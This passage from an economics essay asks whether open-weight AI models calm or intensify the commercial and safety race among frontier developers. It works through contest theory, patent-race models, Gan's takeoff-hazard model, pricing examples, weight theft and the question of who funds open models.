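The gloomiest view of the closed developers' business comes from *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security. It calls the leading models basically commodities and points out that each loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The point about lost value is sound, and the same thing happens to the old model on day 50 of the example. But customers don't pay six times as much for one brand of a true commodity, so something must still set closed models apart.

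The economist David Teece offered a general explanation in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) of why companies that invent something often lose the profits to others. For example, EMI, a British electronics and music company, developed the CT scanner but left the business within a decade, after competitors that were better at selling and servicing medical equipment took over the market. Teece called things like factories, sales networks and service teams complementary assets, because customers need them along with the invention. If an invention is easy to copy, the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to copy.

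Taboga applies this idea to open models. Customers usually buy a whole service, of which the model is only one part. A closed developer can bundle its model with other products, offer contracts that customers' lawyers trust, and learn from its users' data. It also has the data centers to serve everyone who wants its model. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing K3 because it couldn't meet demand. Taboga expects open models to move profits around the AI industry without eliminating them, as free software did in the 1990s, when value shifted towards infrastructure, support and customer relationships.

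Anthropic's most valuable complementary asset may be Claude Code, its tool for programmers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) credits it with 54% of the market for AI coding tools in large companies, and argues that customers have built it too deeply into their systems to replace it easily. PitchBook thinks a lead on tests loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the cost of switching lasts. That may be too optimistic. DoorDash's figure of six months to replace its most embedded models is short, and the frequent changes in market leaders that Demirer and colleagues found would be hard to explain if customers couldn't switch.

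Complementary assets don't always belong to the company that trained the model. Anysphere owns a popular coding tool and could run it on a Moonshot model without most of its customers noticing. Cloud companies own the data centers. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, more than OpenAI took in from all its customers. If models become interchangeable, companies like these are well placed to keep the profits, and customers will get much of the remaining value through lower prices.

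Complementary assets change why a lead matters in the race. A developer that makes its money from a well-integrated product can fall a few months behind without losing its customers at once. But a developer that hasn't won those customers yet has a strong reason to hurry, because a short lead now could bring in companies that stay for years. Taboga's argument is reassuring for Anthropic's shareholders, but it gives little reason to expect a calmer race while most companies are still choosing a supplier.

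Innovators generally keep very little of the value they create, even when no one gives away a copy of their product. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology as extra profit from 1948 to 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers.

At that rate, Anthropic's AI would have to create about $80 trillion in value, roughly two and a half years of American economic output, to justify a market value of $1.75 trillion. The comparison is crude, because part of any company's market value is an ordinary return on the money invested in it, which Nordhaus didn't count, and because some companies may keep far more than the 2.2% average. Still, it gives some idea of how much investors are counting on Anthropic to be an exception.

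Keeping only a small share of the value may not stop companies from competing for it. By Nordhaus's estimate, American businesses kept about two cents of every dollar their inventions were worth, yet they went on inventing for half a century.

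## What the theory of contests says about a smaller prize

American businesses kept inventing for two cents on the dollar, but they might have invented more for four. Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies how much people spend to win a prize, gives a first estimate of how much less AI developers would spend if free models made their prize smaller.

### The simplest contest

Suppose N equal firms compete for a prize worth P. Each spends as much as it likes and never gets the money back. As in a raffle, a firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend R has an expected profit of Px/(x + R) − x.

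The firm should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when PR/(x + R)² = 1. Equal firms spend equal amounts, so R is (N − 1)x and x + R is Nx. Each firm therefore spends

x = (N − 1)P/N²

and all of them together spend (N − 1)P/N. Two firms competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each. If the prize falls to 50, they spend 12.5 each. As long as the number of firms stays the same, halving the prize halves the spending.

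Free models could increase the number of firms, because a new developer can start from someone else's weights instead of training its own. The table compares four cases.

| Prize | Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 50 | 2 | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 60 | 6 | 8.3 | 50 | 1.7 |

In the last row the prize has fallen by 40%, but four more firms have joined and total spending is back at 50. Each firm spends only a third as much as in the first row. That makes the race calmer if the danger comes from the single most advanced model. But if any developer could cause a disaster, six small developers may be no safer than two large ones.

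Adding four firms would take a large fall in the cost of entry, though. A firm enters only if its expected profit covers that cost. When two firms compete for a prize of 100, each expects a profit of 25, and a third firm would reduce that to 11.1. So for exactly two to enter, the cost has to be between 11.1 and 25. For six to compete for a prize of 60, it can be at most 1.7. Free models would therefore have to cut the cost of entry by at least 85% to cancel a 40% cut in the prize. That is believable for a company like Anysphere, which built its coding model on Moonshot's, but much less so for one that wants to overtake Anthropic, because the challenger would still have to pay for the computing.

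How much a firm spends also depends on how much spending improves its odds. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a more general formula, taken from earlier work, in which each firm spends ε times what it would in the raffle above, where ε is between 0 and 1. At 0 the winner is random and nobody spends anything, and at 1 the contest is the raffle itself. If the prize halves while ε rises from 0.5 to 1, spending stays the same. Something like this could happen to AI developers if models become so interchangeable that all customers move to whichever is slightly better.

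The formula also assumes that every firm values the prize equally. bturtel argues in *Flooding the AI Frontier* that free models make it harder for American developers to justify large investments in research, while Chinese developers rely less on expected profit to raise money. Suppose the prize falls from 100 to 60 for an American company but stays at 100 for its Chinese rival. In the raffle, the two then spend in proportion to what they hope to win. The American company cuts its spending from 25 to about 14, and the Chinese one only from 25 to about 23, so the race slows mostly because the American company spends less. bturtel doubts that the effect would be that large, since several American technology giants can pay for AI out of their other businesses.

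### Research as a race to be first

Economists often model competition in research as a race between two or more firms for the same new product or process (Belleflamme 2014, *Patent races*). Glenn Loury, and then Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, developed early models of this kind around 1980. In these models, each firm chooses once how much to invest, and the models relate the number of competitors to the speed of research (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

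*The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) connects patent races to raffles. In a simple case, every dollar of research buys the same small chance of a discovery each month. A firm's chance of being first is then its share of all research spending, as in a raffle, and the expected date of the discovery depends on the total. If firms lose little by waiting, six firms competing for a prize of 60 make the discovery as soon, on average, as two firms competing for a prize of 100.

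In later contest models, firms can watch each other's progress and respond. A firm that falls far enough behind may give up, and the leader can then relax. Free AI models could prevent this by keeping the followers close.

Followers who don't give up may take more risks instead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development, and its title attributes unsafe choices to falling behind. The experiment was meant to separate the effect of a player's position from the effects of the level of danger and the player's own taste for risk. If real developers behave the same way, a free model that helps a follower catch up could make that follower more careful.

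### When the cost of hurrying is a disaster

In the contests so far, hurrying costs only money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams go faster by giving up safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

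A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". It is the difference in value between winning and having a rival win, so it is the closest thing in the model to a prize. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(eN), capped at 1.

With µ at 1, two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity makes both teams completely safe. But with five teams at the lower enmity, the chance of disaster is 60%, higher than with two teams at maximum enmity. As in the raffle, new competitors can cancel the benefit of a smaller prize.

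Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology as one way to reduce enmity. They also found that teams usually take more risks when they know more about one another. With two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each knows both teams' capabilities. An open-weight release shares a technology and also lets rivals measure exactly how good it is.

The size of the prize matters less in this model than in the raffle. If free models halve what every team would get from a working AI, whoever builds it, a team has half as much to gain from winning and half as much to lose in a disaster. It therefore chooses the same level of safety as before. Free models make teams more careful only if they shrink the gap between winning and losing relative to what a disaster would destroy.

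Fudenberg and Koh get a similar result from a model in which two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. In one of their examples, the firms divide a prize, and the firm with the better technology gets the larger share. The monthly risk of a disaster that ends all profits rises as the technology advances. The furthest the firms will go depends on how fast the risk grows and how strongly the shares respond to a lead, but not on the size of the prize. With one set of numbers from the paper, the limit is about 3.5 units of development, and it falls to about 2.5 if a lead moves the shares half as much.

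*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make matters worse. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though they expect to be worse off if AGI arrives. Cheap entry is therefore a more serious problem in this model than in the raffle, where firms stop entering once they expect a loss.

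### Gan's model of a takeoff

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) puts a commercial prize and a shared danger into one model and assigns numbers to both. The model covers a takeoff, the period from AI that can automate the engineering work of machine learning to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

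A developer's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The first factor is the chance that everyone gets through the takeoff without a catastrophe. H is the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A risk of 1% a month for a year gives a hazard of 0.12 and about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The second factor reduces the payoff at a rate r for each of the T months the developer takes to finish. In the last factor, B is what the developer will be worth whether or not it leads the market, Π is the commercial prize for leading, and p is the developer's chance of winning that prize.

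Finishing early makes a developer more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55% of the time.

Slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime, so people know more about controlling each new level of capability when it arrives. Gan uses V for the hazard that one more month of delay removes if all developers slow down. Delay can also add danger, since people are exposed for longer to models that are already risky, but in his main case the benefit is larger.

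If a common rule slowed all developers equally, their odds of winning wouldn't change. They would lose only r for each month of delay, so the best rule for them would keep slowing them until V = r.

A developer deciding alone has less to gain from waiting. It accounts for only one Nth of the total hazard, so its delay removes only V/N. It still loses r, and it also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB). Setting the gain equal to the loss and multiplying by N gives the racing condition:

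V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan assumes three developers, an r of 0.25% a month and a π of 0.50. Under a common rule, the developers accept another month of delay if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard. When they race, a month's delay has to remove at least 8.25 points, 33 times as much. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points.

| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
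|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, prize share 0.50 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, prize share 0.25 | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months a developer has about 2,900 times what it started with. Even a research share of 0.06% is then more than its entire original supply.

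The first row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and assumed that racing developers spend half their computing on research. He then chose κ so that this share would be the equilibrium. The model therefore can't measure how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are racing, but it is more useful for comparing what would slow them down.

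### What shrinks when the prize does

In Gan's model, lowering the prize share from 0.50 to 0.25 lengthens the takeoff by 11 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing on safety lowers the chance only to 54%, because the developers respond by putting all their remaining computing into research. If one developer alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two only cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

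But halving the prize *share* takes more than halving the prize. With three developers, π is 0.50 when Π is three times B and 0.25 when Π equals B, so the prize has to fall by two thirds while B stays the same. If free models reduced both Π and B by two thirds, π would still be 0.50 and the developers would race as before.

Free models might even reduce B more. A company that loses the contest still has a closed model to sell, but that model is weaker than the winner's and closer to what customers can download for free. In jessicata's pricing model, such a company can charge almost nothing. Free models would then take more from the losers than from the winner, and π would rise. In Gan's model, developers put 95% of their computing into research at a prize share of 0.75, the most the model allows.

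The sensitivity of the contest matters as much as the prize, because the racing condition contains only their product, κπ. Halving κ therefore has the same effect as halving π. Free models would do little good if they halved the prize share, π, but also doubled κ by making customers twice as quick to move to the leader. Long contracts and products that are hard to replace would lower κ by making customers slower to move.

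New competitors can undo the benefit here too. If Π falls from 3B to B and the number of developers rises from three to nine, the right side of the racing condition is 8.25% again. This assumes that the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds as much hazard as each existing one, the figure falls to 2.75%. Each developer then slows down a great deal, but there are three times as many sources of danger. At the original prize of 3B, Gan found that if each developer brought its own hazard, total risk rose with each one added, up to five. If the total hazard didn't depend on their number, the chance of catastrophe rose from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four. A fifth made no difference, because research was already at its limit.

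### How much depends on the danger

Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. Gan still assumed that racing developers use half their computing for research, but they now accept a month of delay if it removes 1.7 points of hazard. A common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The prize also explains less of the problem at this level. Removing the contest, by making the prize independent of speed, closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule in the main case but 69% in the 25% case. Both figures overstate the prize's role because they depend on removing the contest first. If each developer already has to bear the full hazard it creates, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap in the main case and 20% in the 25% case. The two causes multiply each other, so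 removing either one first closes most of the gap.

If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, the developers would race past a 50% research share even without a contest, because they are impatient and each bears only a third of the hazard it creates. At a risk of 5%, waiting another month at that share removes 0.31 points of hazard, but a developer with no prize to win would accept the wait only if it removed at least 0.75 points. By the same arithmetic, if the risk is below about 4%, even the common rule would let them put more than half their computing into research.

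Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, and the firms are in danger whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium they find is one in which both firms race. If it is moderate, racing and restraint are both possible, and if it is high, only restraint is. Hiding progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

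Gan's results are hard to use in defense of the normal-technology view. His developers slow down when the prize shrinks because they fear a catastrophe during a takeoff, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there will be such a takeoff. Without that danger, his developers have no reason to hold back, however small the prize, because research has no other downside for them. He leaves the revenue from serving customers out of their payoffs. The results fit better with a mixed position, in which the prize for winning is commercial but the technology could still be catastrophic.

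Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can still use the raffle model, in which research costs money and a smaller prize justifies spending less on it. The argument doesn't depend on a risk of catastrophe, but it does depend on the number of serious competitors staying roughly the same. It is also less reassuring about safety, because a company can cut spending on testing as well as on training.

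### If every developer published everything

The result most favorable to openness in Gan's paper is his third proposition. If every developer publishes its findings about capabilities immediately and in full, they all slow down to the pace the common rule would set, even without that rule.

With publication, all developers work from the same knowledge, so they finish together and none can improve its odds by hurrying. Each developer's research also moves everyone forward, which changes the hazard and the finishing date for all of them in the same proportion. A developer then compares the whole hazard with its own impatience and stops where V = r. Removing the contest alone would leave research at 0.33% of computing, but full publication lowers the average to 0.06%.

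In this result, publication works by making it impossible to win through speed, however large the prize. This differs from free models taking away closed developers' profits, because publication would work even if customers kept paying the same high prices.

Today's open-weight releases fall far short of what the proposition requires. Developers can't fully learn how to make the next model from weights alone, and the releases come late. Gan points out that a delay gives the publisher a head start until the release, which restores part of the contest. With his κ, a four-month head start multiplies a developer's odds by 1.35.

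The leading developers also keep their best research private, and Gan notes that this gives them a reason to speed up again. Anthropic and OpenAI can still get ahead of each other no matter what Moonshot publishes. The proposition would apply to them only if they published their own findings.

That would be hard to arrange while developers have foreign rivals. The model covers only developers in one country, and Gan acknowledges that published findings would reach others abroad. If American companies published everything and a Chinese military laboratory published nothing, the laboratory could build on their work and keep its own improvements. If the companies shared their findings only with each other, they would have to keep foreigners out, and any company could leak the findings.

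Gan also assumes that each developer chooses one research share for the whole takeoff. A real company could change its plans if it learned it was a month behind, and one that had agreed to publish everything could change its mind just before the last important discovery.

### Who would choose to open a model

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when a developer would voluntarily open its models. In their model, a team that does so gets benefits from outsiders, such as bug fixes, improvements and a better reputation with recruits, but its rivals can also build on its work. Each team cares only about its position relative to its best competitor, so it opens its models if doing so helps it more than it helps that competitor.

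Suppose three teams have progress scores of 100, 95 and 80. If the third team opens its model, it gains 3 points, and the leader, which learns little from it, gains 1. The third team is then 18 points behind the leader instead of 20. If the leader opens its model instead, it also gains 3 points, but the second team gains 5 from seeing the best work in the field. The leader's advantage would fall from 5 points to 3, so it keeps its model closed.

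This matches what the companies do. Moonshot and Alibaba release weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed. But Gan's proposition requires the leaders to open their models, and they have the least reason to do so as long as they care mainly about staying ahead. Mladenovic and colleagues think policymakers should consider a team's position in the race when they offer incentives for openness. For example, the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source developers from certain requirements, but this may matter little to a company protecting a lead.

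Their model can't show whether openness calms the race, because it doesn't include speed, danger or a prize whose size can change. They judge outcomes by total scientific progress. Opening an AI model adds to that total, so they may count as good an outcome that someone worried about a takeoff wants to avoid.

### Weights that are easy to steal

Theft can also reduce the value of winning. If a rival can easily steal the best model's weights, the winner won't be the only one with the model for long. Losing is also less frightening, since the loser can expect to have the same model soon. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, theft lowers e. Better security makes winning more valuable and losing worse, which gives both sides more reason to race.

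Suppose a government values sole possession of the best model at 10 a month and expects to keep it for a year. Being first is then worth 120. If it instead expects spies to copy the weights after two months, being first is worth only 20, and the government has much less reason to cut corners on safety to be first.

This is a reason to expect a side effect from better security, but it is far from enough to show that security is bad overall. A thief might remove the model's safeguards or be more reckless than its owner. The threat of theft might also push the winner to use its advantage quickly, before anyone could copy it.

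Theft could still weaken the strategic prize in a way that today's open models can't, because a spy can take a model that Anthropic has never released, while Moonshot can publish only its own models.

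## Why open models may fail to slow the race or may speed it up

In the raffle, a firm spends less whenever the prize shrinks. Real firms sometimes spend more when a competitor makes their old product worthless, and a free model can do that in a day. A free model can also let developers and governments that had fallen too far behind rejoin the race. Where free models do calm the race, the effect lasts only as long as somebody pays to train them.

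### Escaping from competition

Economic theory mostly predicted that competition would reduce innovation, while many studies found that it increased innovation. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found both effects in data on 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting the firms' US patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited. They measured competition as 1 minus each industry's average profit, after the cost of capital, as a share of sales. Innovation rose with competition until this index reached about 0.95, where profit was about 5% of sales, and then fell.

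Innovation can also change the level of competition. Aghion and colleagues therefore repeated the test using changes in competition caused by government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatizations and the European single market, and found a curve of the same shape.

They explain it with a model of two firms. Suppose a firm one step ahead of its rival earns 10 and the rival earns nothing. Under mild competition, two level firms earn 5 each, so getting ahead is worth another 5. Under fierce competition, level firms earn nothing, so getting ahead is worth 10 and both do more research. But fierce competition weakens the incentive for a firm that has fallen behind. Catching up would earn it 5 under mild competition, but only a chance to get ahead later under fierce competition.

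Whether more competition speeds up or slows down research depends on how often the firms are level. When competition is mild, level firms do little research and stay level for a long time, so more competition mostly speeds up research. When competition is fierce, one firm soon gets ahead and the other has little reason to catch up, so more competition mostly slows research down. In the British data, industries whose firms had similar productivity innovated more at any given level of competition, and the curve relating their innovation to competition was steeper.

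Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, so a free model could make them hurry. jessicata's pricing model leaves this out because it has only one closed seller. Suppose two developers each have a model worth 10 a day to each of 100 customers, and each could build one worth 12. While they are level, they split the customers at a price of 2 and earn 100 each. If one gets ahead, it can charge all 100 customers 2, the difference in value between its model and its rival's, and earn 200.

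| Best open model | Earnings when level | Earnings when ahead | Gain from getting ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Worth 9 | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| Worth 10 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The open model eliminates the profits developers earn while they are level, but it doesn't reduce a leader's profits, because the rival's model had already limited the leader's price. A single seller would gain 200 from the upgrade in all three cases. Free models therefore increase the reward for hurrying only if they cut profits on the old model by more than they cut profits on the new one. It is not enough that only the newest model earns a margin when yesterday's is free.

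Easier copying, by contrast, lowers research effort when firms are level. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, a firm level with its rival puts in research effort of √(h² + 2Δπ) − h. Here π is a leader's profit, Δ is the share of it that a level firm gains by getting ahead, and h is the rate at which a follower catches up by copying, without doing research. With π at 0.5 and no copying (h = 0), effort rises from 0.71 under the mildest competition (Δ = 0.5) to 1 under the fiercest (Δ = 1). If h then rises to 0.5 while Δ stays at 1, effort falls to 0.62. A release that shared the leaders' own methods might therefore calm the race between them, but OpenAI can learn little from Moonshot's weights about how Anthropic got ahead.

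Some events in 2026 look like attempts to escape competition. In June, Village found that an open model was the strongest choice at some budgets. By the end of October, closed models led at most of those budgets. In September, Mills (2026) described AI companies as shifting from having the best models to competing on cost, in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*. *Open weights are quietly closing up*, by the software developer Alderson, compares open models to generic drugs, which push pharmaceutical companies to sell new treatments that are a step ahead.

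Competition among closed labs can have the same effect, though. In June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI cut o3's API price by 80%. The Chinese journalist 心怡 (2026) gives this example in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* ("the greater the capital spending, the shorter the lead"), and also counts 21 changes at the top of the LMArena leaderboard in 39 months. If competition among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already removes most of what they could earn when their models are equally good, free models can reduce those earnings only a little further, and so add little to the pressure to get ahead.

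It is also unclear where AI developers would fall on the British curve. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, which would put it slightly above 1 on the index and past the peak. But it made that loss because it spends so much on research. If we count only the cost of serving customers, its margin in the first half of the year was above 80%, which would put its index below 0.2, a sign of very little competition.

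Instead of building a more capable model, a developer can escape competition from open models by making its current one cheaper to run, or by building the other defenses that Taboga lists, such as better distribution and closer customer relationships. These responses are much less worrying than a faster takeoff, although a developer that needs fewer chips to serve its customers can use the spare ones for research.

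### When leads get shorter

A closed model earns the most while no free model can match it. In July, Lambert judged in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Epoch AI's measurements show no such narrowing. But Mozilla found that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If that continued, closed models' leads would get shorter.

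Suppose a closed model earns 100 a month until a free one matches it, and training its replacement costs 400. A developer that wants to stay ahead has to train a new model each time a free one catches up.

| Length of each lead | Training cost per month | Profit per month |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 44 | 56 |
| 6 months | 67 | 33 |
| 4 months | 100 | 0 |
| 3 months | 133 | −33 |

As its lead over free models shrinks from nine months to four, the developer more than doubles its spending on training. With a lead of less than four months, it does better to stop training new models. Shrinking leads can therefore speed up the race at first and then end it. The turning point depends on how much a model's advantage over the free alternative earns each month, relative to the cost of the model's replacement. Customers who stay after a free model has caught up effectively lengthen the lead, and growing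 demand raises the monthly earnings. Mills reported that the price war might hurt margins but was increasing demand.

Some Chinese developers have already given up. In May 2024, DeepSeek cut its API price to about a hundredth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo. Within two weeks, Alibaba had cut prices by up to 97% and Baidu had made its main models free. 心怡 explains that the big companies could recover their losses by renting out computing power, while start-ups' running costs were higher than the big companies' prices. In January 2025, Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI stopped training very large models. By August, more than 70% of 17 developers in one survey were raising prices. Low prices thus reduced the number of competitors but did not end the race among the rest.

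Anthropic seems to be near the table's break-even row, since its third-quarter operating loss was small relative to its revenue. But much of its spending is a bet on models it hasn't sold yet. It has large cash reserves, so it could afford to keep training through several short leads. If it expects AI to start improving itself, it may think the losses are worthwhile.

Shorter leads also make it financially riskier for a developer to delay releasing a finished model for safety. Unless followers depend on distilling the released model, each month of delay is a month of lost sales. In the example, a two-month delay costs 200 whether the lead is nine months or five. With a nine-month lead, the developer would still earn 700, enough to cover the training bill of 400. With a five-month lead, it would earn only 300, so the delay could turn a profitable model into a loss.

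Anthropic's experience with Mythos shows how delaying a release can become harder to justify. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, an essay from July 2026, recounts that Anthropic finished the main phase of training in February. In April, it gave a preview of the model to a small group of companies that maintain critical software, so they could fix weaknesses first, and it released Fable 5 in June. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 three months and ten days after Anthropic announced the preview program. *Moonshot's Red Queen* suggests that developers will have to decide how to act if a new capability will be public in two months anyway. Withholding a model from thousands of defenders might then do more harm than releasing it.

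K3 was weaker than that comparison implies. According to the same essay, it was unlikely to approach GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's tests of cyber abilities, which were what had worried Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites K3, released ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. K3 did rival the American models on key benchmarks, but that doesn't show it had closed the gap in hacking. OpenAI still delayed Astra in August, after K3's release. So far, the fear of being matched hasn't stopped developers from delaying a model they consider dangerous.

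### Help for those who had fallen behind

The commenter who objected to jessicata's post imagined a case in which the Chinese government thinks it is too far behind to catch up in AI and spends its money on other ways to protect itself from a rival's AI. Then someone releases an open model. Chinese researchers learn from it and get close to the best models, and the government decides that a large AI program is worthwhile after all.

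jessicata replied that this was about open models making closed ones easier to train, which could help a lagging company as much as a lagging state. The commenter agreed that a company would find training easier, but pointed out that it would also earn less from the result. A government cares much less about sales, so the help matters more to it than the lost profit.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government and a company would each have to spend 100 to reach the frontier, and each values reaching it at 60, so neither tries. An open model then halves the cost to 50. The government goes ahead because it still values reaching the frontier at 60. The company stays out because it would now have to compete with a free model and expects to earn only 20.

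jessicata then asked whether a government's payoff would really be so different from a company's, which depends on how much better its model is than the free one. The commenter thought it could be. A government may believe that the first country to open up a gap of a certain size can win any economic or military contest that follows. But an open model also makes that gap harder to reach, because it improves what everyone else has. A government that still thinks it can reach the gap has to spend more, while one that decides it can't may give up. jessicata's doubt is therefore reasonable for the leader, but the objection holds for a government that the open model brings back into contention.

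The best reply is that releasing a model's weights doesn't give others the means to train a better one. In a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander recalls that he and others opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because they imagined AI as an algorithm that, if leaked, would let anyone become a frontier developer. With today's models, he writes, people can use the weights but can't improve on the frontier, because that takes a great deal of computing power. Developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026, according to a count cited in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), but adapting a model is far easier than training its successor.

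A free model may even persuade a government not to build its own, since a government that mainly wants AI for its tax office can download one. The objection is strongest for a government that has plenty of chips but lacks know-how, or that wants a better model than others can download. Gan found that each developer races harder when there are more developers, so even one such newcomer could make the others race harder.

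China no longer fits the commenter's example, because Chinese companies now release many of the best open models. Their success has given Americans a strategic reason to compete. When Meta released several small open models in August 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented American open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot. He opposed restricting foreign models and asked the US government to remove hurdles for American ones, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Zuckerberg has a commercial interest in that request, but it could still lead the government to spend money or loosen rules. In that case, free models would have given politicians a new reason to race, even though they reduced an existing one.

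### Who pays for free models

Training a model takes expensive hardware and electricity, so volunteers can't sustain open models the way they sustain much open-source software. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the Cornell professor Artzi (2026) asks where the money will come from. Some of it will come from companies that sell something people need along with a model.

Companies that sell chips or computing power can profit from open models, and Nvidia is the clearest case. It plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. Cheap models encourage people to use more AI, which increases demand for the chips that run them. According to Artzi, Nvidia also benefits when many companies train models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Cloud companies have a similar interest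 because they rent out computing power. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that Google designed its free machine-learning software, TensorFlow, to work smoothly with the special chips in its data centers.

None of these sellers needs a calmer race. Nvidia also sells chips to closed developers, and would lose business if free models led them to train less. It plans to spend an average of $1.3 billion a quarter, while Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. With its planned budget, Nvidia can keep good free models available, but probably can't keep them close to the frontier without other people's research.

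A shortage of chips can give a developer a reason to release its weights. Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted K3, but releasing the weights could let other companies serve the rest, according to Scientific American.

Xu and colleagues show how a developer's openness can change with its market. In their economic model, a developer sets a fee and decides how freely to share information, tools and rights with a company that builds an application on its AI model. Sharing makes the AI model cheaper to adapt, but some of what the developer publishes also makes it easier for the company to switch to a rival later. The company's experience with the first AI model makes it more likely to stay.

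If that experience matters little, the developer expects to lose the customer anyway, so it shares everything and charges a high fee while it can. If experience matters more, the developer keeps the high fee but shares less, to make leaving harder. If experience matters a great deal, it charges a low fee to build up the customer's experience, and can share more again, though not everything. A developer that is open today may therefore become less open once it has customers worth keeping. Forcing a developer to share everything can backfire, because it may give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee.

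Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to explain why developers accept the cost of openness. They combined open models' documentation with usage data from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By their preliminary estimates, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to future benefits, which arise when outside developers build on an open model and its owner learns from their work, making the next model better and attracting more users.

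Their method assumes that developers chose the level of openness that was best for them, then infers how valuable the future must have been to justify that choice. It can't easily distinguish a sound investment from a mistake or an unobserved subsidy. If developers released weights only in the hope of future profits, and those profits don't arrive, many will eventually stop.

Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) also models openness as a tradeoff between faster progress and immediate revenue. Small firms with few applications of their own prefer to stay closed and sell access. Firms that already dominate the applications gain little from outsiders, because their own resources are much larger. The case for openness is strongest for firms between those extremes. Jamison and Yu also credit Habibi with evidence that the incentive to open a model may decline as the model approaches the frontier,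 which would limit how close free models come to the models they are supposed to constrain through competition.

### Signs that open models are closing

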